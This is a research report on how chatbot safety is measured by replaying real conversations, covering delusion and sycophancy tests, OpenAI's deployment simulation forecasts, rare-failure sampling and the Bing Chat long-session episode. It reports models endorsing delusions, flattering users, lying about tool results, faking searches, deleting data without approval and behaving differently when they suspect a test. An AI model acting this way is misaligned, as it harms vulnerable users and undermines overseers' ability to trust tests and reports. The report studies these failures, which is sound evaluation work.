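To study length, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window and left the window unchanged. They did this only with GPT-5.4. In conversations where users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it received only the window, and in 41.1% when it also received the preceding 350 messages.

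The 30.0% and the 41.1% come from different sets of conversations. At each length, the researchers kept only windows with enough earlier messages, so windows near the start of a conversation dropped out. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 19% of the time in short conversations and 41% of the time in long ones however much history it receives. If half the replies came from each group, the overall failure rate would be 30%, and it would rise to 41% once the short conversations dropped out. The researchers repeated the analysis with a constant set of windows for delusional behavior and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm test also has only 40 windows from six people, so a few conversations could greatly affect the result.

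More history also brings in more of the old chatbot's replies, many of them harmful. GPT-5.4 may simply have copied those. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this equation for each group of behaviors:

y = α + β₁ · (N / 100) + β₂ · (p / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that show the same behavior. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same, and β₂ is the effect of a 10-point increase in p when N stays the same.

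| GPT-5.4's behavior | Rate with up to 20 messages | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 11.1% | about +6 points |
| Delusional | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | about 21% | no clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | under 1% | no clear effect |

If two histories differ in length by 100 messages, but 40% of the chatbot's earlier replies endorse a delusion in both, the equation predicts that GPT-5.4 will endorse a delusion about 4 percentage points more often after the longer one. The 6-point increase in relationship behavior is more than half of the original rate of 11.1%.

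This analysis rules out the simplest kind of copying, but β₁ isn't the effect of length alone. The longer history may contain the same share of delusional replies but more declarations of love, or a user who has become more distressed, and β₁ includes the effects of these differences too. Isolating length would require something like the controls in the previous section, such as adding 100 messages of unrelated conversation. Removing any messages should help if length causes the damage, but if the content does, the developer has to remove or correct the messages responsible.

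### How much newer models have improved

Every model scored lower than the original transcripts on the four groups of harmful behavior, though some only slightly. The original replies showed delusional behavior 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 70.0% for Grok 4.20.

Part of the drop comes from selection, as in Li and colleagues' experiment on conversations that had gone badly. The researchers picked windows in which the original chatbot had shown the behavior, so even the same chatbot would probably show it less often on a second attempt.

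GPT-4o allows a rough check, because it wrote at least 64% of the original replies and the researchers also tested it on the same windows:

| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

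About half of the 70.6-point fall in delusional behavior appears when GPT-4o answers again. The fairer measure of progress is the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same histories, which is still large at 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6).

Selection may not explain all of GPT-4o's drop. In the original conversations, ChatGPT may have used hidden instructions, memories from other chats or a different version of GPT-4o. If any of these made its behavior worse, the replay understates how badly it would behave for users of the product.

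Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o showed more delusional behavior than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behavior in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional behavior but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of replies, so a model can avoid encouraging a user and still fail to help.

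Reasoning before answering made Qwen3 models almost immune to planted errors in the running-sum experiment, but it did little to reduce delusional behavior. GPT-5.4's rate fell by only 2.6 points at its high reasoning setting, and the interval for that change includes zero. One Qwen model's written reasoning suggests that this is because the history changes how the model interprets the conversation. The model correctly wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but then concluded that the conversation was a story in which it was alive through the user's love.

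### How the limits could bias the results

The borrowed histories probably make the better models look worse than they would be in their own conversations. Suppose the chance that a model endorses a delusion is 4%, plus 15% of the share of earlier replies that did so. In a borrowed history where 80% of the replies endorse delusions, its rate is 4 + 0.15 × 80 = 16%. In a long conversation where it writes every reply, its rate settles at about 4.7%, the solution to r = 4 + 0.15r. The 16% would still be the right estimate for a user who switches to the new model, or whose chatbot is upgraded to it, in the middle of an old conversation.

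The judge's mistakes probably make the effect of history look smaller than it is. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper reports a moderate κ of 0.566 for the grading method, and a κ of 0.509 for GPT-5.1, the judge it used, on these 16 behaviors. For example, if a judge catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies, a true rise of 10 percentage points appears as (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6 points.

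This reasoning assumes that the judge is equally accurate at every conversation length. The judge, GPT-5.1, also reads the whole history before it grades a reply, so a long history could make it stricter or more lenient. The researchers set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, so it misses more real cases. These misses lower the measured rates of harmful behavior but raise the measured rate of failing to discourage self-harm, because the judge may overlook a reply that did discourage it.

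The choice of conversations could make the effect of history look smaller or larger than it is. The researchers preferred windows that make sense without the earlier conversation, which probably weakens the effect of adding it. But the added messages come from people who went through a delusional spiral, so they probably do more harm than 350 messages about recipes would. For the same reason, none of these percentages estimates how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Estimating that would require replaying a representative sample of conversations.

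With only 18 participants, who each contributed between 3 and 99 windows, chance could also skew the results in either direction. The researchers recalculated their main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and the direction of every difference stayed the same. A single person's transcripts are therefore unlikely to have produced the differences, but this check can't show how the models would treat people unlike these 18.

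Anonymization may have biased the results toward safer behavior. The software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes adding professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. A model that recognizes from such details that it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user.

### Conversations that start well

Many of the conversations in *DelusionEval* had gone wrong long before the tested reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also tested ordinary chats that began well. The benchmark checks whether a chatbot follows rules meant to prevent unhealthy attachment, such as not flattering users, not claiming to have feelings, and not hiding that it is an AI from someone who seems to think it is a person.

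In the main test, models answered 969 opening messages, of which 322 came directly from WildChat and the rest were rewritten from real messages. For the continuation test, Huang and colleagues found 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules and a later one broke at least one of them. At each turn, the tested model received the real conversation so far and wrote a reply. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies on 728 checks, each testing one rule in one conversation.

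| Model | Checks failed, all opening messages | Checks failed, unedited opening messages | Checks failed, continued conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 14.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 18.2% | 24.0% |

The higher rates don't show that later replies are worse, because a model has at least two chances to fail each check in a continued conversation: it fails if any of its replies breaks the rule. If Grok-4.7 broke a rule in 14.6% of replies, independently, it would fail 1 − 0.854² = 27% of checks over two replies, more than the 20.1% it actually failed. Its failures are probably not independent, and the conversations differ from the opening messages, so this calculation doesn't show that later replies are better either. Measuring the effect of length would require a separate failure rate for each turn.

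The models' ranking is more informative because the same counting rule applies to all of them. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.73 across the 15 models included in both, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra took the first two places each time. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often in the continued conversations. A developer who relied on opening messages would have overrated both models for longer chats.

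Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra came out after the opening messages became public, so their developers could have trained on those messages. Huang and colleagues have kept the continued conversations private, so the two models' lead on those conversations is good evidence that the models have improved more generally.

### Anthropic's tests on conversations begun by older models

Companies can run similar tests on their own users' conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic described giving new Claude models real conversations about suicide, self-harm or mental health that older Claude models had begun. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. The new model reads the older model's replies as its own and has to continue from there. Anthropic gave results for the same models on two other tests, one with a single message from a user at clear risk and one with simulated conversations:

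| Model | Appropriate replies, single message | Appropriate replies, simulated conversations | Appropriate replies, real conversations begun by an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score within 1.5 points of one another on single messages, but 55 points separate the best from the worst on the real conversations. The single-message scores therefore gave almost no indication that Opus 4.1 would rarely recover from a conversation that had already gone badly.

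The columns come from different conversations, so a drop from one column to the next doesn't measure the effect of length. Opus 4.5 scored higher on the real conversations than on the simulated ones, but that difference could be chance. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, gives a 10-point margin of error for Opus 4.5's score on the simulated test. On the real conversations, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

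The system card also corrects the 70% score that Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.5 on the real conversations, which came from an earlier version of the model. The two versions' scores differed by 21 points on the same test, so reported results should include the exact version as well as the model's name.

Anthropic's December results for sycophancy depend even more on the kind of test. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. But when they continued a broad set of real conversations from older models, they corrected course only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time, respectively. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that encouraged it to push back, sometimes more than users liked. Anthropic did not select these conversations for sycophancy, so some may have needed no correction, and the percentages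 aren't success rates in the usual sense.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test that gave new models conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The improvement could be smaller on a random sample, because choosing conversations where older models failed favors a newer model that fails in different places. Anthropic had also used the patterns it found in such conversations to create training examples for Opus 4.7. The test therefore shows that the model improved on a known weakness, but it is less informative about weaknesses nobody has found yet.

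User pushback may be one reason why later turns are harder. In logs from March and April 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of advice conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. A test of opening messages contains no pushback, because the model hasn't replied yet. But the gap may overstate the effect of pushback, because the grader counted giving in to a challenge as a form of sycophancy, and a model can't do that if nobody challenges it.

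### The feedback that replay leaves out

None of these replays can show how the new model's replies would affect the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how 19 people and their chatbots influenced each other, using 390,447 messages between them. The study shares many researchers with *DelusionEval*, and the two seem to use largely the same transcripts, so they aren't independent evidence.

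A language model labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. Mehta and colleagues then modeled the log-odds of a delusional message, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is delusional divided by the probability that it isn't:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α sets the speaker's baseline. The chatbot and the user each have two z terms, one for the influence of the other's earlier messages and one for the influence of their own. Each delusional message raises the matching z, which is then multiplied by e^(−λ) every turn. The influence halves every ln 2 / λ turns, and β sets its strength.

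| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect because their influence lasted longer and built up. For a typical participant, the baseline chance that a chatbot message was delusional was about 7%. Adding the average effect of the chatbot's earlier messages raises it to about 19%.

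The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is consistent with chatbots and users reinforcing each other's delusions, but doesn't prove it. If a user's condition worsened for some other reason, both sides might produce delusional messages for a while, which could show up as influence in the model's estimates. The labeling may add to the problem, because the language model that labeled each message was also given the three messages before it. A delusional message could therefore make the next few look delusional too, and most of the estimated influence fades over about that many messages.

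If the estimates are roughly right, replaying one reply at a time understates the difference between a good model and a bad one. When a model declines to endorse a delusion, it becomes less likely to endorse it later, and so, to a lesser degree, does the user. A replay loses this benefit because the history at the next turn contains the old chatbot's endorsement instead of the model's reply. It also understates the harm from a model that behaves worse than the old chatbot, because the user's recorded messages don't reflect the encouragement that model would have given.

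Simulated users can supply the missing feedback, though they may not behave like real people. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano imitate Reddit users, giving it five of each person's posts as examples. The simulated users talked with GPT-5 and two small open models for 34 turns, and every reply stayed in the conversation. Delusion-related language increased when the posts came from people who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and stayed level or declined when they came from similar users who had no such posts.

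That contrast alone doesn't show that the chatbots caused the increase, because GPT-5-nano might exaggerate a troubled character over 34 turns whatever the chatbot wrote. In a further experiment, Shimgekar and colleagues adjusted the chatbot's replies to the current level of delusion-related language, and the increase became much smaller. The chatbot's replies therefore affected how the simulated users wrote, which replaying fixed messages could not have shown.

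## Forecasts made before release and checked against real traffic

A company can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by replaying a random sample of its traffic, rather than conversations that went wrong. If it records the estimate before looking at the new model's traffic, it can later check how accurate the estimate was. OpenAI has done this with several ChatGPT models and published the inaccurate estimates as well as the accurate ones.

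### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, they used conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2:

1. They picked user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic. Every message had the same chance, so they sampled by turn and not by session.
2. They kept the history up to and including that message and deleted everything after it.
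3. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
4. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. GPT-5 then checked each reply for 20 known kinds, using fixed grading instructions.
5. They recorded the share of replies with each kind of misbehavior as the forecast, and froze it.
6. After release, they graded a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies with the same instructions and compared the rates.

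The forecast for hateful content was 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 39.0. The other categories range from graphic violence to lying about what a software tool returned.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that took place between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

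The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which nobody could have adjusted to fit the outcome but which came too late to inform the release.

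### Whether misbehavior will rise or fall

In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content. None of the models produced any in that test, although the real rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. Missing such a rare behavior is a weakness of the hard prompts, but ten cases are too few to be sure which method is better on the other behaviors.

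The 92% also depends on hindsight, because it includes only cases where the rate turned out to change a lot. Before release, a developer has only the forecast. In 12 cases in the same data, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold, and it got the direction right in 10. Both errors were for GPT-5.2, where it predicted large falls in help with violent crime, which became more common, and in graphic violence, which hardly changed.

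### How close the predicted rates were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91. The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. Calculated from the published rates for that model, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

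Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter comparison with this no-change forecast. If a behavior occurs in k of n real replies and the forecast was p, the score is

−[k · ln p + (n − k) · ln(1 − p)] / n

A low score means that the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

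A few behaviors largely decided this result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, while the no-change forecast missed the increase. But the simulation was less accurate by about the same margin on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Excluding fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate on average.

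The grades for fabricated facts may be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category, and the company later described its judge for the category as less precise than others. But dropping a bad result after seeing it would bias the comparison, and the simulation would have looked much worse if the category for lying about tools had been excluded.

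Earlier versions of the analysis also produced different results. The registered data gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the mistake raised the p-value for the simulation's comparison with that forecast from 0.20 to 0.66. Another correction weakened the evidence that the simulation beat estimates based on the hard prompts, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The forecasts from March 6, the only ones made before GPT-5.4's release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

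The simulation was closer than a no-change forecast on only three of the nine behaviors whose rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, but on eight of the 11 that changed more. Grouping the behaviors by size of change favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed. Still, a developer relying on a no-change forecast would get no warning that a new model will lie about its tools three times as often.

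The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Test environment or changed histories

A forecast can miss because the histories have changed since the sample or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on histories from its own deployment. Write A for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's histories, B for its simulated rate on its own deployment's histories, and C for its real rate. Then

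A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A / B is the error from changed histories, because the model and the test environment are the same in both runs. B / C is the error from the environment, because both rates come from the same deployment. The two errors can partly cancel. If A is 15, B is 10 and C is 20, the old histories raise the forecast by 50% and the test environment halves it, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

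The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed histories can explain at most that much of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, which leaves at least an eightfold error from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem, which they have since addressed, was that the test used different software from ChatGPT's to generate replies. Tools are also hard to reproduce, since a web search in a test may not return what the user would have seen.

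GPT-5.4's simulated rates were still far from the real ones when it was run on histories from its own deployment. This is evidence that drift was not the main cause of error here, since using those histories would have removed the worst misses if older histories had caused them. A developer in this position would gain more from making the test environment match the product than from collecting newer conversations.

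The result covers a narrow range of conditions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and the histories were only about 6 to 15 weeks older than the traffic they were used to forecast. A new product feature or a very different model could change the conversations much more. OpenAI also left out conversations with attached files and those from its coding agent, where inputs may drift in other ways.

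For 14 of the 20 behaviors, the real rate changed by less than 2.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a 2.5-fold error could hide the change or reverse its apparent direction.

OpenAI now reduces the effect of the environment by comparing one simulation with another. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed conversations from the same source with both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol. If the environment halves the measured rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. But the comparison doesn't help if the environment affects only one model, for example because only the new model misuses a tool that the test reproduces badly.

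The same card reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior such as concealing uncertainty. Some of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. To check a forecast, a company has to keep a working copy of the whole measurement procedure as well as the predicted numbers.

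### Recent traffic and old public chats

Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast that was too high would be about 24 per 100,000 with WildChat and 18 with recent traffic.

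This is a modest loss, considering how much prompts drifted even within the WildChat period. The old conversations were less useful for comparing models. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Age is only one difference between the two sources. WildChat's users knew their chats would become public, which probably discouraged them from discussing private matters. In the sample described in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The gap between 2.44 and 1.75 therefore combines the effects of age, a different group of users and shorter conversations.

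The old data also fail more on some behaviors than on others, which an average doesn't show. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviors closely tied to tool use, such as promising to continue a task in the background. Errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, because the average error for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. Larger errors on these behaviors still make sense, since WildChat comes from a time when chatbots used tools much less.

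Old conversations can reveal faults that first appear in a new model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when that model continued WildChat conversations, it showed the behavior at a rate similar to that in real use. The users' questions only had to create an opportunity for the behavior, and a simple request for a calculation could do that.

### Choosing a sampling window

Rates of misbehavior also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median behavior, the rate varied more across the weeks of a single deployment than between one model and the next. For the behaviors whose rates changed most, the switch to a new model made the larger difference. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions, so it may not all reflect drift in users' messages.

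A developer therefore has to decide how far back to sample. A longer window provides more conversations and averages over unusual weeks, but its histories are older. Suppose that a rate moves steadily by 5% a week, and that a developer can afford to replay the same number of conversations from each week in the window. For two behaviors, one that appears in 10 of each week's replies and one that appears in 100, the errors are roughly:

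| Window | Error from the age of the histories | Margin of error, 10 cases a week | Margin of error, 100 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5% | ±62% | ±20% |
| 4 weeks | 10% | ±31% | ±10% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | ±18% | ±6% |

Four weeks is a good compromise between the two behaviors in this example. Twelve weeks works about as well as four for the rarer behavior, but worse than one week for the more common one. A company with as much traffic as OpenAI can avoid the compromise by replaying more conversations from the latest week or two. Williams and colleagues used long windows, including more than seven weeks of GPT-5.2 traffic, and later concluded that the most recent data might have been better.

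How often developers need a new sample depends on what has changed. The WildChat result suggests that ordinary conversations remain useful for years as a rough guide to which behaviors are common. But weekly variation is large enough to hide a typical difference between two models, so a developer comparing a new model with the current one should replay the same fresh histories with both. Resampling also makes sense after a new tool or feature is added, even if the model stays the same.

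Neither finding supports an exact schedule, because nobody has varied only the age of the conversations. An experiment could do this by replaying conversations from 1, 4, 12 and 26 weeks ago with one model in one test environment, then comparing each set of rates with the rates in this week's real traffic.

### Why simulating more turns added little

The method grades one reply per history, although after release the conversation would soon include the new model's own earlier messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. They give no figures, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

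One likely explanation is that real histories already contain most of what makes late turns difficult. A random sample of user messages includes twentieth turns as often as they occur in use, along with the old model's mistakes and the user's corrections. The replays in the previous section suggest that such histories can greatly change a model's next reply. A forecast based on them includes this effect without simulating further turns.

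The old model's mistakes may differ from the new model's. The comparison between A and B includes this difference, because the histories for B came from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The combined effect of this difference and any drift in what users wrote was at most about 2.5-fold. The old model's histories therefore seem to be an adequate substitute for the new model's own when the two models are similar. A developer who switches to another company's model can't assume the same.

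Another possibility is that more turns would help, but that errors in simulating the user's messages canceled out the benefit.

Grading one reply at a time also misses anything that happens across several. Fabricated facts appeared in about 0.32% of GPT-5.4's real replies. If these cases were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one fabrication. If they were all concentrated in a few conversations, the chance would be close to 0.3%. The rate per reply is the same either way, but many more users would encounter a fabrication in the first case.

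Like other replays, the method also misses how users respond to the new model. A model could gradually encourage someone to depend on it through replies that each look acceptable. GPT-5.4's real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Feedback between the model and its users might explain the difference, but so might the test environment.

Tests with simulated users can follow a whole conversation, but their results don't always match real use either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, reports such a test for a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In difficult conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI is investigating the discrepancy. Both results could be right. The simulated users were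 deliberately difficult, and a problem that affects only a few vulnerable people could be too rare to show up in an experiment on ordinary traffic.

### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample is a poor way to find very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one case appears in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

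This assumes that the test environment reproduces the failure and that the grader recognizes it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about three times as many conversations as there are per failure:

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 conversations | Chance of seeing it in 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
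| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9.5% | 30 million |

Rare failures still matter in a widely used product. Chatterji and colleagues report that people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A failure that affected one message in 10 million would have happened about 260 times a day.

Estimating how often a failure occurs takes more cases than finding one. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million replies would contain about five cases, but a given sample could easily have two or eight. The grader's mistakes also matter more when a behavior is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms for every true case of a behavior that occurs once in a million replies.

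An audit for unknown kinds of misbehavior has an even higher detection limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could use about 700,000 real conversations to rule out any new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. The evidence that it can find new problems comes from one case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

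Developers can find rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then reweighting the results to reflect all traffic. Suppose a type of failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a filter selects 1% of conversations that contain 90% of those failures. The failure rate among the selected conversations is 90 times the overall rate, so replaying a million of them would produce about nine failures. Multiplying that rate by 0.01 gives the rate of the filtered failures across all traffic, 0.09 per million conversations.

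To use the filter, evaluators need some idea of where failures will occur. It won't help with a new kind of failure in conversations that look harmless, or with one that depends on a tool the old model didn't have. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Even a test that covers the right topics can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own replies and asked whether each came from real traffic or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as evaluations, depending on the group of tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

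The traditional tests included coding, mathematics and safety tasks, and the model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, to identify them. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or people trying out what ChatGPT could do. These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether the possibility of a test comes up in its reasoning while it works. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly referred to a possible test of its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of safety tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

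It is harder to build a test that a coding agent can't distinguish from real use, because the agent depends on files, networks and the results of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the agent's tools. In one experiment, a judge compared simulated runs with the originals. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was basic. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the code, the original conversation and other aids.

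OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on its employees' coding tasks. The simulation predicted that the new model would more often take serious actions that users would object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI reports that it found an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

The results for a later model are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, where the monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A judge picked Astra's simulated runs as the real ones 42.6% of the time.

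When OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, slightly better than the 53% for all tasks. That advantage should have shrunk if Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, though this check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' coding tasks differ from outside use, so the flag rates don't directly forecast how Astra behaves for customers.

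## Failures that tests missed and real use revealed

Even realistic tests before release miss some failures, as several companies have reported about their own tests. Some of those tests lacked the inputs that caused the failures, while others included suitable inputs but measured the wrong thing.

### Bing Chat and very long sessions

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Microsoft's blog series *The new Bing & Edge* reports that 71% of users gave its answers a thumbs-up in the first week. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft had not intended. In the best-known example, according to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose during a two-hour conversation that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife.

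Microsoft wrote that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". People also used the chatbot for entertainment, which the company had not fully foreseen. The inputs in real use therefore differed from those in the tests, but it is less certain that session length caused the failures. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It published no experiment to separate the two explanations. A tester could have separated them by asking provocative questions at turn 2 and ordinary ones at turn 30.

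Microsoft first responded by limiting the inputs instead of changing the model. It capped sessions at five turns and cleared the history after each session, which kept use closer to what the company had tested. Microsoft noted that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but those chats made up a larger share of total use. If the other 99% averaged six messages, the longest 1% would contain at least 7.8% of all messages. Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the cap to six turns within days. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* later reported a cap of 15.

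### GPT-4o's flattery

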